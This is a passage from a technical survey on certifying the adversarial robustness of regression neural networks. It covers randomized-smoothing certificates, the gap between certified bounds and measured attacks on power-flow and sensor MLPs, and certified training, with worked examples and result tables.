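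For the ramp network at x = 0.5, those percentiles are 0.4 and 0.6, and this range is exact. The ramp never decreases and the noise is symmetric, so the median of its noisy predictions is f(x). Median smoothing therefore leaves the ramp unchanged, which preserves its accuracy, but the prediction moves by 0.1 instead of 0.068. Adding the spike has almost no effect on the percentiles. The steep ramp shows a drawback of median smoothing, because about half of its noisy predictions at x = 0 are 0 and half are 1, so the certified range is 0 to 1.

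In practice, the user works from samples, sorting n noisy predictions and picking one high enough in the list that the true percentile is below it with the required confidence. The position to pick depends only on a binomial count, so the confidence level holds for every n. With 10,000 samples and 99% confidence, the upper limit for the ramp is roughly the 5,910th smallest prediction, or about 0.615 instead of 0.6.

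Median smoothing works for any model with numerical outputs. Chiang and colleagues applied it to the corner coordinates of object detectors' bounding boxes, and *FS-IQA* (2025) applies it to image-quality scores. *Certifiably Robust Image Watermark* (Jiang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) uses it to bound the share of a hidden watermark's bits that a decoder recovers. This approach gave better certificates than treating each bit as a separate classification.

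### Guarantees that a prediction is acceptable

*RS-Reg* (Rekavandi, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein, 2024) lets the user set a band around the true value y and a probability P. Its certificate guarantees that, for every perturbation up to the radius, a random prediction falls in the band with probability at least P.

Their basic result covers a single noisy prediction, f(x + e), without any averaging. If it is acceptable with probability at least p at the clean input, the result of Cohen and colleagues gives a radius of

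R = σ(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(P))

Suppose the true value for the ramp network at x = 0.5 is 0.5, the tolerance is 0.2 and σ = 0.1. Then p = 0.954, and for P = 0.9 the certified radius is 0.041, while the true radius is about 0.07. The certified radius is smaller because the formula covers the worst possible shape for the set of acceptable inputs, whereas here that set is an interval around x.

RS-Reg's guarantee can also apply to the average of many noisy predictions if the outputs have a known range. Suppose the acceptable predictions average 0.5, the band ends at 0.7 and no prediction exceeds 1. Up to 40% of the noisy predictions can then equal 1 without pushing the average out of the band. If predictions could reach 100, only about 0.2% could be that high. The main theorem for averages holds only as the number of samples goes to infinity, and it assumes that the acceptable predictions average close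 to f(x).

Alpha-smoothing removes the need for a known range. It sorts n noisy predictions, discards a share α from each end and averages the rest (Rekavandi, Farokhi and colleagues, 2024, *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized α-Smoothing for Regression Models*). The result is the ordinary mean when α = 0 and approaches the median as α approaches one half. If at most αn predictions fall outside the acceptable band, trimming removes all of them, so the average lies inside the band.

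If each of 50 noisy predictions is acceptable 90% of the time, all 50 are acceptable in 0.5% of cases. If the 5 highest and 5 lowest are trimmed, the average of the rest is guaranteed to be acceptable 62% of the time, which is still worse than using one noisy prediction. Trimming 10 from each end raises this to 99%. The share trimmed from each end has to be somewhat larger than the share of bad predictions.

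The radius formula is the same as before, except that a smaller number q replaces P. Here q is the acceptance rate each noisy prediction needs for the trimmed average to be acceptable with probability P. With 500 predictions, α = 0.49 and P = 0.9, q is about 0.54. In the ramp example, the certified radius rises from 0.041 to 0.16.

These methods promise different things:

| Method | Prediction it covers | Centre of the tolerance | Promise for every δ up to R |
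|---|---|---|---|
| Mean smoothing | The exact average g | g(x) | The shift is at most ε |
| Median smoothing | The exact median | None needed | The median stays between two percentiles found at x |
| RS-Reg | One noisy prediction, or an average if the range is known | The true value y | It is acceptable with probability at least P |
| Alpha-smoothing | The trimmed average of n noisy predictions | The original network's prediction f(x) | It is acceptable with probability at least P |

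A band around y limits the actual error, but a user can check it only on labelled data. *TrajRS* (2026) has the same limitation, because it certifies predicted pedestrian paths by their distance from the path the person took.

The theory behind alpha-smoothing requires the band to have a fixed centre. Zhang and Frank point out that centring the band on the smoothed prediction would invalidate the guarantee, because the centre would be random too. A band around f(x) has the advantage of also limiting how far smoothing has moved the prediction, but f is not the model in use.

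### Using the variance and the slope

Zhang and Frank centre their certificate on g(x) and measure more about the noisy predictions to get tighter bounds than the output range alone gives. The simplest version needs only C, the variance of those predictions.

Let ρ be the ratio of the noise density centred on x + δ to the density centred on x. Averaging over the shifted noise is the same as averaging over the original noise with weights ρ. The weights average to 1, so

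g(x + δ) − g(x) = E[(f(x + e) − g(x))(ρ − 1)]

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the average of a product to the product of the two root mean squares. The first is √C. For Gaussian noise and a perturbation of length R, the second is √(exp(R²/σ²) − 1). The shift is therefore at most

√C × √(exp(R²/σ²) − 1)

Setting this equal to the tolerance ε and solving for R gives the certified radius:

R = σ√ln(1 + ε²/C)

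Zhang and Frank derive the formula differently, using the calculus of variations to find the worst function with variance C. That function is g(x) plus a multiple of ρ − 1. Cauchy–Schwarz holds with equality for it, so no method that uses only the variance can give a tighter bound.

The second certificate adds the gradient of g, written G. By Stein's lemma, G = E[f(x + e)e]/σ², so a user can estimate G from the same noisy predictions without differentiating the network.

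The proof splits the noisy prediction into a straight-line trend and a remainder:

f(x + e) = g(x) + G·e + remainder

The trend contributes exactly G·δ to the shift, which is at most R‖G‖. It also accounts for σ²‖G‖² of the variance, leaving C − σ²‖G‖² for the remainder. Since the remainder is uncorrelated with e, we can subtract the linear part of ρ − 1 before applying Cauchy–Schwarz. Adding the two contributions gives

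|g(x + δ) − g(x)| ≤ R‖G‖ + √(C − σ²‖G‖²) × √(exp(R²/σ²) − 1 − R²/σ²)

For the ramp network at x = 0.5 with σ = 0.5, C is 0.129 and ‖G‖ is 0.683. The limits on the shift for R = 0.1 are:

| What the certificate uses | Limit on the shift |
|---|---|
| Output range | 0.080 |
| Variance | 0.073 |
| Variance and gradient | 0.071 |
| True shift | 0.068 |

The gradient adds little here because the straight-line trend accounts for 90% of the variance. The gradient matters most when the noisy predictions vary a lot but have almost no trend. If G were zero, the gradient certificate would become seven times tighter, while the variance certificate would stay the same.

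One of Zhang and Frank's test functions is the ramp, applied to the first of two inputs. With 5,000 samples and a tolerance of 0.2, their variance-and-gradient certificate gave an average radius of 0.241 over ten test points, compared with 0.102 for alpha-smoothing. None of the radii exceeded the true radius.

### Certified radii on images

The main experiments use images and convolutional or other large networks, so they are only indirect evidence about MLPs. They also use a stronger certificate that includes the mean prediction and output range as well as the variance and gradient. This certificate has no closed form, but Zhang and Frank prove that the worst-case function varies only along the gradient's direction, so they compute the certificate by solving a one-variable problem numerically.

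One network estimates the rotation angle of a handwritten digit. With a tolerance of 10 degrees, the method's mean certified radius over 100 images was 0.210 with the gradient and 0.090 without it, against 0.120 for alpha-smoothing. The other network estimates a person's age from a photograph. With a tolerance of 6 years, the mean radius was 2.152 with the gradient and 1.651 without it, against 0.817 for alpha-smoothing. Alpha-smoothing certified no radius above zero for 6 of the digits and 59 of the faces.

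These radii are L2 lengths with pixel values between 0 and 1. A digit image has 784 pixels, so a radius of 0.210 covers a change of only about 0.0075 to every pixel at once. For the faces, the per-pixel change is about 0.019.

Each result above uses the noise level that gave the method its largest mean radius. The next table shows how strongly the radius depends on that choice. The digit row for Zhang and Frank uses 95% confidence instead of 90%, which is why it ends at 0.207.

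| Task and method | σ = 0.06 | σ = 0.12 | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation, Zhang and Frank | 0.078 | 0.068 | 0.081 | 0.156 | 0.207 |
| Rotation, alpha-smoothing | 0.120 | 0.049 | 0.002 | 0 | 0 |
| Age, Zhang and Frank | 0.126 | 0.239 | 0.617 | 1.520 | 2.152 |
| Age, alpha-smoothing | 0.097 | 0.100 | 0.147 | 0.526 | 0.817 |

The results for the two methods aren't quite comparable. Zhang and Frank set the "success probability" of both to 0.9, but for their own method this is the confidence that the certificate is correct, while for alpha-smoothing it is the probability that a smoothed prediction is acceptable. Alpha-smoothing is also centred on f(x), whereas their certificate is centred on g(x), so only alpha-smoothing is penalised when smoothed predictions drift away from f(x), as they can when σ grows. This probably explains part of alpha-smoothing's collapse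 on the rotation task.

### Confidence intervals that hold only in the limit

Median smoothing and alpha-smoothing count how many samples fall on one side of a limit, and exact confidence intervals exist for such counts. Variances and gradients are averages of quantities that may have no upper limit. For these, Zhang and Frank use intervals based on the central limit theorem, which reach their stated confidence only as the number of samples goes to infinity. They acknowledge that the certificates therefore have no strict guarantee at any finite sample size.

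In an extreme example with σ = 0.5, the ramp network's spike is 10 million high but still only 0.000002 wide. In 99% of runs, 10,000 samples at x = 0.5 miss the spike and give a variance close to 0.129, which leads to a certified shift of slightly more than 0.07 for R = 0.1. But moving the input to 0.4 raises g by almost 0.9, so the certificate is false in nearly every run, whatever its nominal confidence.

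A known output range rules out hidden spikes of that size. It also bounds the predictions and their squares, so Hoeffding's inequality can give strict intervals. These intervals are wider, so the certified radii would shrink.

Trained networks are unlikely to behave like the spike example. On one digit, the radius computed from 10,000 samples was within 5% of the one computed from 50,000. However, the rotation experiments use the sampled mean without a confidence interval, and an attack broke the tolerance within 2 of 100 certified radii. Zhang and Frank attribute these two failures to sampling error of the expected size.

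Another of their checks suggests that gradient estimates need particular care when there are many inputs. The trend can't account for more than the whole variance, so σ‖G‖ can't exceed √C. For one face, with σ = 0.06, they estimated C at 0.971 from 10,000 samples, which limits ‖G‖ to 16.4. They estimated ‖G‖ at 27.7, so at least one of the estimates must be wrong. The variance formula alone gives the radius they report for this face, 0.109, so the impossible gradient estimate doesn't seem to have affected it. This should be much less of a problem for a regression MLP with a handful of inputs, because the sampling error in the gradient grows with the number of inputs.

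### The cost in computing time

Zhang and Frank's method took 5 to 10 seconds to produce a certificate on an A100 graphics processor, mostly to run the network on 10,000 noisy images. Certifying a classifier usually takes 100,000 noisy samples per input, according to Voráček (2024), in *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness*. This is often more than necessary, since a few samples may be enough to show that an input can't be certified. Voráček uses a confidence sequence, an interval that stays valid however often the user checks it, so that sampling can stop as soon as the answer is clear. The method suits certificates based on counts, including those from alpha-smoothing.

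A small MLP can make 10,000 predictions in very little time, but the user has to average at every prediction, not only when computing a certificate. Averaging fewer noisy predictions is faster but leaves more random error. At σ = 0.5, an average of 20 noisy ramp predictions has a standard deviation of 0.08, which is more than the 0.071 shift the certificate allows. The guarantee for g is of little use for such an average unless the user also allows for this error.

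### The cost in accuracy

More noise makes g more stable but moves it further from f, as the ramp network shows. The middle column gives the range bound for R = 0.1, and the last column gives the smoothed prediction at x = 1, where the original network predicts 1.

| σ | Limit on the shift | Smoothed prediction at x = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.383 | 0.96 |
| 0.25 | 0.159 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 0.080 | 0.80 |
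| 1 | 0.040 | 0.68 |

At σ = 0.5, smoothing changes the prediction at x = 1 by 0.20, more than twice the largest change the perturbation can cause. If the original prediction was correct, smoothing introduces a definite error to protect against a smaller possible one. A predictor can therefore have a large certified radius and still be inaccurate.

*Certified Human Trajectory Prediction* (2024), which applies mean and median smoothing to forecasts of people's paths, reports the same trade-off. Zhang and Frank also report it for age estimation. The largest σ they tried gave the largest radius, but the smoothed model's error grew with σ. Even without smoothing, the model was off by 6.73 years on average, more than the 6-year tolerance.

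Schumann, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction*, measured the trade-off for models that forecast the paths of vehicles. They averaged 20 noisy predictions and tested the result against attacks, without computing any certificates. Errors are average distances from the true path, in metres. For a model called ADAPT on a driving-simulator dataset, noise on the observed positions had this effect:

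| σ | Error without an attack | Error under an attack of up to 1 m |
|---|---|---|
| No smoothing | 1.17 | 2.95 |
| 0.25 m | 1.42 | 2.72 |
| 0.5 m | 1.94 | 2.53 |
| 1 m | 6.58 | 5.72 |

Moderate noise reduced the error under attack but increased it without an attack, while 1 m of noise made both errors much worse. The effect also depends on where the noise is added. When Schumann and colleagues added noise to the vehicle's control inputs, such as acceleration, and recomputed the path, the noisy paths stayed physically plausible. At the setting matched to σ = 0.25 m, the error under attack fell to 1.43 m and the error without an attack stayed at 1.16 m.

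Schumann and colleagues also tested smoothing on a second model, Trajectron++, using recordings from German roundabouts. The best smoothed version without retraining cut the error under the weakest attack from 4.99 m to 1.41 m, but it raised the error without an attack from 0.12 m to 0.34 m. These results don't support their conclusion that smoothing reduces accuracy on normal data at most marginally. Whether the lower error under attack justifies the higher error without one depends on how often attacks happen.

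## How far apart are proved and measured robustness?

A certificate bounds the worst-case deviation from above, while an attack or a test set bounds it from below. Let D be the largest deviation that any allowed perturbation can cause, A the largest that a search has found, and C the certified limit. Then

A ≤ D ≤ C

The order reverses for radii. For a fixed tolerance, the certified radius is at most the true safe radius, which is at most the size of the smallest damaging perturbation found by search. If a search finds a damaging perturbation inside the certified radius, either the certificate is false or the certificate and the search apply to different functions.

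The whole gap, C/A, is the product of C/D, which measures how loose the bound is, and D/A, which measures how much the search missed. For the fuel-consumption MLP with 64 hidden units, C/A was 0.0731/0.0452, or about 1.6. Neither factor can be larger than that, but we can't tell from C and A alone how much each contributes. For the version with 16 hidden units, exact methods computed D, so we know that C was 1.3 times D.

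The ramp network shows that a large gap can be misleading. At x = 3 with noise of size up to 2.5, the input lies between 0.5 and 5.5. The clean prediction is 1 and the lowest possible prediction is 0.5, so D = 0.5. A gradient search that starts at x = 3 finds a slope of zero and never moves, so A = 0. Interval arithmetic gives a range of −4 to 5.5, so C = 5. The search result therefore makes the network look perfectly stable when its prediction can change by 0.5, and the interval bound overstates that change by a factor of ten.

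Tighter bounds and better searches both narrow this gap. CROWN's linear bounds give exactly 0.5. A search that starts from a random allowed input has a 10% chance of starting between 0.5 and 1, where the slope is 1 and following it leads to the worst case. A search with five random starts finds the worst case about 41% of the time.

### How much of the gap comes from loose bounds

When the exact worst case is out of reach, a tighter method applied to the same network gives a minimum for the looseness of the weaker one. *Scaling Mixed-Integer Programming for Certification of Neural Network Controllers Using Bounds Tightening* (2024) makes this comparison for 100 MLPs. Each imitates a model predictive controller, which chooses every control action by solving an optimization problem. The input domain contains all the starting states from which the controller can keep the system within its limits.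 For networks with six layers of ten units, the proved output ranges had these average widths:

| Method | Average width of the output range |
|---|---|
| Intervals | 130.29 |
| CROWN | 51.64 |
| CROWN with optimized slopes (α-CROWN) | 36.53 |
| Linear programs for each unit's range | 33.37 |
| Mixed-integer programs for each unit's range | 22.78 |

Every range in the table contains the true range, so the true width is at most 22.78 on average. So at least 82% of the width of the interval bounds was looseness, as was more than half of CROWN's width and more than a third of α-CROWN's. The linear programs improved on α-CROWN by only about 9%, which fits the convex relaxation barrier described earlier. The mixed-integer programs are not limited by that barrier.

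Depth strongly affects how tight the bounds are. On wide networks with a single hidden layer, even the weak methods gave fairly tight bounds, because there were no later layers to magnify the early errors. For a shallow regression MLP, the gap from this source is therefore probably smaller than the table suggests.

### Worst-case noise is not typical noise

Even an exact bound and an exact measurement can be far apart if the bound covers the worst perturbation and the measurement covers random ones. For example, a perturbation δ shifts the prediction of a linear model f(x) = w·x by w·δ. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a perturbation of length r can shift the prediction by at most r‖w‖, and the shift reaches this maximum when δ points in the same direction as w.

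Now let δ have length r and a random direction, so that δ = ru, where u is uniformly distributed over all vectors of length 1. The average of (w·δ)² is

r² Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢwⱼ E[uᵢuⱼ]

If i and j differ, E[uᵢuⱼ] is zero, because flipping the sign of uᵢ gives an equally likely direction. If they are the same, all d averages E[uᵢ²] are equal and add up to 1, so each is 1/d. The sum therefore reduces to r²‖w‖²/d, and the root-mean-square shift is

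r‖w‖/√d

A random perturbation typically has √d times less effect on the output than the worst-case perturbation of the same length, where d is the number of inputs. The factor is 28 for a handwritten-digit image with 784 pixels, but only 2 for a regression MLP with four inputs. A very large gap between proved and measured robustness on a network with few inputs therefore usually needs another explanation.

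The largest shift found by random sampling grows very slowly with the number of draws. With 784 inputs, the largest of 10,000 random shifts is typically about 14% of the worst case, and reaching half of the worst case would take roughly 10⁵⁰ draws. For a linear model, the gradient gives the worst direction immediately. It is usually a good starting direction for a network too, because a smooth or piecewise linear function is close to linear over a small enough ball.

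If noise instead moves each input independently by up to r, the worst shift is r times the sum of the absolute weights, and the root-mean-square shift under uniform noise is r‖w‖/√3. The ratio of the worst shift to the root-mean-square shift is √(3d) when all the weights have the same size, which is about 48 for 784 inputs. It falls to √3 when one weight dominates, however many inputs there are.

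### A theorem for linear regression

Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022) proved in *Probabilistically Robust Learning* that this difference also affects the best accuracy a linear regression model can achieve. They assume that the inputs are independent standard normal variables and that the true value is y = θ₀·x + z, where z is Gaussian noise with variance σ². The model predicts θ·x. With clean inputs, the best choice is θ = θ₀, which has an average squared error of σ².

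They then perturb each input by a random δ from an L2 ball of radius r. For each data point, they find the smallest level that the squared error exceeds with probability at most ρ, then average these levels over the data. With a small positive ρ, large errors on a few rare perturbations do not affect the result. To compare this with adversarial robustness, they treat ρ = 0 as requiring the model to withstand every perturbation.

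The model θ₀ shows where the result comes from. Its clean error on a data point has size |z|, and the worst perturbation raises this to |z| + r‖θ₀‖. The average squared error becomes

σ² + 2r‖θ₀‖E|z| + r²‖θ₀‖²

If r and ‖θ₀‖ stay fixed, the added error for ρ = 0 doesn't depend on the number of inputs, d. For ρ > 0, the shift is about r‖θ₀‖Φ⁻¹(1 − ρ)/√d, so the added error shrinks in proportion to 1/√d. The theorem also shows that when the best model is chosen for each criterion, the added error from withstanding a share 1 − ρ of perturbations vanishes as d grows for every fixed ρ > 0, but the added error from withstanding all of them does not.

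The theorem describes the limit as the number of inputs, d, grows, so the approximation needs a large d when ρ is very small. With 784 inputs and ρ equal to one in a million, the random shift is still about 17% of the worst-case shift. With ten inputs, the approximation would be of little use for a ρ this small.

The experiments by Robey and colleagues use image classifiers, but they show how large the gap between random and adversarial perturbations can be in trained networks. A standard network labelled 94.38% of clean images correctly on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. Its accuracy fell to 91.31% with random changes of up to 8/255 to each pixel, and to 1.25% with changes of the same maximum size chosen by projected gradient descent (PGD). Neither figure involves a certificate, so loose bounds can't explain the gap. A network they trained to withstand most random perturbations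 scored 93.77% under random noise and 0.71% under attack.

For an ordinary sensor, a worst-case certificate may therefore rule out a network that would almost never fail in use.

### Exact worst cases for power-flow networks

Venzke and colleagues made an early measurement of the gap with the MLPs described earlier, which predict generator output from the demands across a power grid. They generated 100,000 demand patterns by Latin hypercube sampling, which spreads the values of each demand evenly over its range, then trained on 80% of the patterns and tested on the rest. To keep the exact computation manageable, they forced 80% of the weights to zero during training. They trained five networks for each grid and averaged the results.

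The next table shows violations of the generators' limits, in megawatts. The "largest in the data" column covers all 100,000 demand patterns, including those used for training. The worst case comes from a mixed-integer program that covers every allowed pattern.

| Nodes in the grid | Demands (inputs) | Average on test data | Largest in the data | Computed worst case | Worst case ÷ largest in the data |
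|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 3 | 0.07 | 2.5 | 2.8 | 1.1 |
| 30 | 21 | 0.00 | 1.7 | 3.6 | 2.1 |
| 39 | 21 | 0.71 | 51.9 | 270.6 | 5.2 |
| 57 | 42 | 0.24 | 4.2 | 23.7 | 5.6 |
| 118 | 99 | 8.21 | 149.4 | 997.8 | 6.7 |
| 162 | 113 | 9.11 | 228.0 | 1,563.3 | 6.9 |
| 300 | 199 | 15.33 | 474.5 | 3,658.5 | 7.7 |

For the grid with 118 nodes, the worst violation equals 23.5% of the grid's maximum total demand. The test results gave little reason to expect this, since the networks' mean absolute error was only 0.31% of the generators' ranges.

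Two other ratios are even larger. On the 118-node grid, the largest violation of a power line's limit was 15.6 megawatts in the data and 510.8 in the worst case, 32.7 times as much. On the 57-node grid, the largest distance between a predicted and a correct generator setting was 0.5% of the generator's range in the data and 18.6% in the worst case, a ratio of 37.9. The paper's abstract describes the gap as up to one order of magnitude, which fits most of the results but not these two.

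The solver ran until its upper and lower bounds met, so a loose relaxation can't explain these ratios. The samples missed the worst cases. Each demand comes close to its limits somewhere in the data, but a random pattern almost never has dozens of demands at damaging extremes at once. The worst cases lay at the edges of the input domain, so training on a wider domain than the one in use helps.

A simple sum would show much the same effect. Suppose a model adds up d demands that vary independently and uniformly over ranges of equal width. With 3 demands, the largest of 100,000 sampled sums comes within about 3% of the largest possible sum. With 99 demands, the largest possible sum is 17.2 standard deviations from the centre, but the largest sampled sum is typically only about 4.4 from it, a ratio of 3.9. With 199 demands, the ratio is about 5.5. The ratios in the table also rise with the number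 of inputs, so much of the gap may come from the size of the domain rather than from erratic behaviour by the networks.

The ratios are even larger for violations of a limit than for predictions. If the limit in the sum of 99 demands were 3 standard deviations above the centre, the samples would exceed it by 1.4 standard deviations and the worst case by 14.2. The ratio of violations would be about 10, although the ratio of the values themselves is only 3.9. For a regression network, the difference in the output's units is often more informative than a ratio.

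The way the grid uses the predictions also contributes, because their errors can add up at one generator, called the slack generator. The network doesn't predict this generator's output directly. Instead, the generator makes up any difference between total demand and the total output predicted for the others. In 18 of the 35 networks, the worst generator violation occurred there.

Venzke and colleagues compared the worst cases only with their random samples, not with the results of an attack. A gradient search would probably have found much larger violations than appeared in those samples, so the table is better evidence of the limits of a test set than of testing in general.

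### Whether the power-flow maxima are exact

These maxima depend on a shortcut that fixes some units as on or off because they never switched in the data. It fixes 17.1% of the units as on and 39.4% as off. Venzke and colleagues justify it only by citing earlier work on "ReLU stability". The shortcut is a weak point because, in their own results, the samples miss the parts of the domain where the largest errors occur.

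If the program fixes a unit as off, the solver leaves out every demand pattern that would switch it on. The reported maximum is therefore exact for only part of the domain, and the true maximum over the whole domain can be higher but not lower.

The comparison with the data still holds despite this problem. The solver returns a demand pattern that produces the reported violation, and anyone can confirm it by running the network on that pattern, so the true ratios are at least as large as those in the table. But it remains unproved that no allowed demand pattern can cause a larger violation, or that the networks for the 57-node grid never overload a power line.

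### Average errors can rank networks in the wrong order

*Physics-Informed Neural Networks for Minimising Worst-Case Violations in DC Optimal Power Flow* (Nellikkath and Chatzivasileiadis, 2021) applies the same approach to smaller MLPs, with three hidden layers of 20 units. It does not describe using data to fix units. It reports average violations on unseen samples and worst cases over the whole domain, but not the largest violation in the data, so its figures compare typical with worst-case behaviour.

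The experiment on the 118-node grid used a standard network and four versions trained with an added penalty for breaking the rules of the power-flow problem. The table shows violations of generator limits in megawatts.

| Training | Average on unseen data | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.66 | 572 |
| Penalty on the squared violation | 0.58 | 209 |
| Penalty on the absolute violation | 1.57 | 246 |
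| Penalty on all the optimality conditions | 3.01 | 209 |
| Exponential penalty on the violation | 3.23 | 177 |

The network with the highest average violation on the test set had the lowest worst-case violation. The standard network had the second-lowest average of the five, but its worst case was more than twice as large as any other network's. This is partly because Nellikkath and Chatzivasileiadis chose the penalty weights that gave the lowest worst-case generator violation, even where this made the average worse. The results still show that a low average error is not evidence of a low maximum error.

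### Attacks on smoothed regressors

For randomized smoothing, Zhang and Frank compared certified radii with the results of an attack. They used their digit-rotation network and their strongest certificate, with σ = 0.5 and a tolerance of 10 degrees.

For each of 100 digits, a binary search over radii up to 5 looked for the largest radius at which PGD could not move the smoothed prediction by more than 10 degrees. At each radius tried, PGD ran from five starting points and averaged 2,000 noisy predictions at every step. The noise samples stayed the same throughout each digit's search, so that random differences between samples would not hide the effect of a perturbation.

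For the 82 digits where the attack gave a radius below the limit, the mean certified radius was 0.146 and the mean attack radius was 0.504. The ratio of attack radius to certified radius had a mean of 3.41 and a median of 3.48. Zhang and Frank consider this comparable to the gaps found for smoothed classifiers, where true robustness often exceeds the certified level by a factor of two or more.

The average leaves out the other 18 digits, for which the search reached its limit of 5 without finding a damaging perturbation. Their certified radii averaged about 0.20, judging from the published means, so their ratios average at least about 25. Including them would raise the overall mean ratio to at least 7. The median would change much less and is the better summary here.

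It isn't clear how much of the gap comes from the certificates. A weak attack misses damaging perturbations, which makes the attack radius too large. (The paper's discussion of limitations wrongly says that a weak search may underestimate the radius.) The binary search can make this worse, because it tries a radius of 2.5 first and never tries a smaller one if PGD fails there. A failed attack can't establish that the certificates for the 18 digits at the limit are sound, although Zhang and Frank call them "definitively sound".

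The certificates are also loose because each one has to hold for every function with the same mean, variance, gradient and output range, including functions much less well behaved than the trained network. Running the network on more noisy copies of the input reduces the statistical margin but doesn't remove this looseness. Closing the rest of the gap would require more information about the network.

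In the two failures mentioned earlier, the certified radii were 2.6 and 1.5 times the attack radii. Sampling error, which Zhang and Frank blame, would have to be very large to produce a factor of 2.6, especially since most certificates have a wide margin.

Another possible explanation is that the attack and the certificate average angles differently. The certificate treats angles as ordinary numbers, so the average of 170° and −170° is 0°, while the attack averages them as directions on a circle, which gives 180°. The two smoothed functions therefore differ whenever the noisy predictions fall on both sides of the jump from 180° to −180°. This could make a valid certificate appear to fail, and could distort the ratios for other digits. An attack on the age-estimation network would avoid this problem, because ages don't wrap around, but Zhang and Frank ran the attack only on the digits.

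## Can training make the guarantees tighter, and what does it cost?

Certified training adds the output bounds to the training loss. This can lower a certified limit on the error either by reducing the true worst-case error, which makes the predictions more robust, or by bringing the limit closer to that error, which only makes existing robustness easier to prove.

### The worst-case squared error

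Ordinary regression training minimizes the average of (f(x) − y)² over the training data, where y is the correct value, or label, for x. Suppose a method such as interval arithmetic or CROWN proves that the prediction stays between ℓ and u for every allowed perturbation δ of x. The squared error grows as the prediction moves away from y, so over an interval it is largest at one of the two ends:

(f(x + δ) − y)² ≤ max((ℓ − y)², (u − y)²)

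Certified training minimizes the average of the right-hand side. The bounds are computed with multiplications, additions and maxima, so training can use their gradients as it uses the gradient of the ordinary loss.

Suppose the ramp network has a training example at x = 0.5 with y = 0.5 and noise of size up to 1. Interval arithmetic gives an output range of −0.5 to 1.5, so the certified loss is 1, but the true worst-case loss is 0.25. Changing the weights so that the network computes its output as 1 − ReLU(1 − ReLU(x)) lowers the certified loss to 0.25 without changing any prediction. The function must become flatter to lower the loss further. A network that always predicts 0.5 has zero loss on this example but fits the other training examples badly.

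Adversarial training minimizes the error that an attack finds instead of an upper bound on the error. The attack's error can be far below the worst case, so a small training loss does not guarantee a small worst-case error. If the search never leaves a flat part of the ramp, as in the earlier example, adversarial training is the same as ordinary training on that input. A user can still certify an adversarially trained network afterwards, but the bounds may be loose because they were not part of the training loss.

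### A fuel-injection sensor

*Neural Network Virtual Sensors for Fuel Injection Quantities with Provable Performance Specifications* (Wong, Schneider and colleagues, 2020) is an early regression study. Its MLP estimates how much fuel enters an engine from a series of readings by one sensor and a single reading by another. The MLP has one hidden layer of 32 ReLUs because it has to fit on an engine controller. Based on the noise they observed, the researchers allowed errors of up to 1% in each reading of the first sensor and 0.1% in the reading of the second. They computed ℓ and u by the dual route during training.

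The table shows relative errors averaged over 1,000 test examples. The last three columns give the error under the worst perturbation of each example, as found by PGD, computed exactly with a mixed-integer program, or bounded by the dual method.

| Training | Clean | Random noise | PGD attack | Exact worst case | Dual bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 6.61% | 8.76% | 43.88% | 45.63% | 50.09% |
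| With randomly noised examples | 6.79% | 7.86% | 33.38% | 35.07% | 40.29% |
| Certified | 10.78% | 10.89% | 16.40% | 16.51% | 16.84% |
| Certified for large quantities only | 6.53% | 8.21% | 34.26% | 35.55% | 38.78% |

Certified training lowered the dual bound by 33 percentage points and the exact worst case by 29. About 88% of the drop in the bound therefore came from greater robustness, and the rest came from the bound becoming tighter.

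The error on clean inputs rose by about 4 points. The certified network also did worse than the standard one under random noise, so it is the better choice only if the user cares about the worst case. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that a fuel sensor may never encounter worst-case noise. For ordinary sensor noise, training on randomly noised examples gave the lowest error.

The 16.51% guarantee is an average of 1,000 worst cases, so individual predictions can exceed it. For the smallest fifth of the fuel range, the average worst case was 34.52%, and individual examples can be worse. The guarantee does not cover inputs outside the test set.

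The last row of the table shows a network trained on a mixed objective, with a weight of 0.8 on the ordinary loss over all the data and 0.2 on the certified loss over examples in the top two-fifths of the range, where accuracy matters most. In the top fifth, its exact worst case was 9.03%, practically the same as the 9.05% from full certified training. Its clean error there was 2.78%, compared with 6.76% from full certified training and 2.53% from standard training. Most of the accuracy that full certified training lost in this range was therefore not needed for the guarantee. It was probably lost because 32 units can't fit the whole range well under the stricter objective. The network trained on the mixed objective was less robust elsewhere, with an average worst case of 107% in the bottom fifth.

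### Bounds over a whole domain

The certified squared loss requires a correct value y, so it applies only around labelled examples. A limit on the output requires no label, so training can penalize violations of it over the whole input domain. *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* (Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues, 2025) does this for networks that predict how to run a power grid. Each load can vary between 60% and 100% of its nominal value. During training, CROWN bounds the worst violation of each operating limit over that domain, and the average of these bounds is used as a penalty.

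The researchers tried two designs, each with three hidden layers. A "power network" predicts generator settings directly. A "voltage network" predicts the voltage at every node, from which fixed formulas calculate currents and power. These formulas multiply voltages by currents, so CROWN also needs linear bounds on the products, which are tight only if the voltage and current ranges are narrow. Training therefore starts with the penalties on voltage and current, and adds those on generator power 250 epochs (passes through the data) later.

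After training, the researchers used α,β-CROWN to compute tighter certificates. The table shows bounds on the worst violation of a generator's active-power limit, in multiples of the grid's base unit. The final column gives the largest violation among 5,000 test samples.

| Nodes in the grid | Power network, certified | Voltage network, certified | Voltage network, test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 57 | 2.37 → 1.31 | 68.89 → 0.73 | 0.10 → 0.30 |
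| 118 | 6.06 → 1.14 | 70.98 → 2.32 | 1.21 → 1.48 |
| 300 | 29.73 → 16.50 | 171.85 → 17.20 | 3.80 → 3.70 |
| 793 | 38.86 → 4.11 | 3,820 → 4.66 | 0.75 → 0.76 |

In each cell, the first number is for ordinary training and the second is for training with the CROWN penalty. For the power networks, the certified limits fell by 44% to 89%. The paper's text gives a minimum reduction of 55%, but that seems to be the share that remained. For the voltage networks, the certified limits fell by 90% or more. The certified violation of line limits fell to zero on the smallest grid and by a factor of at least 7 on the others.

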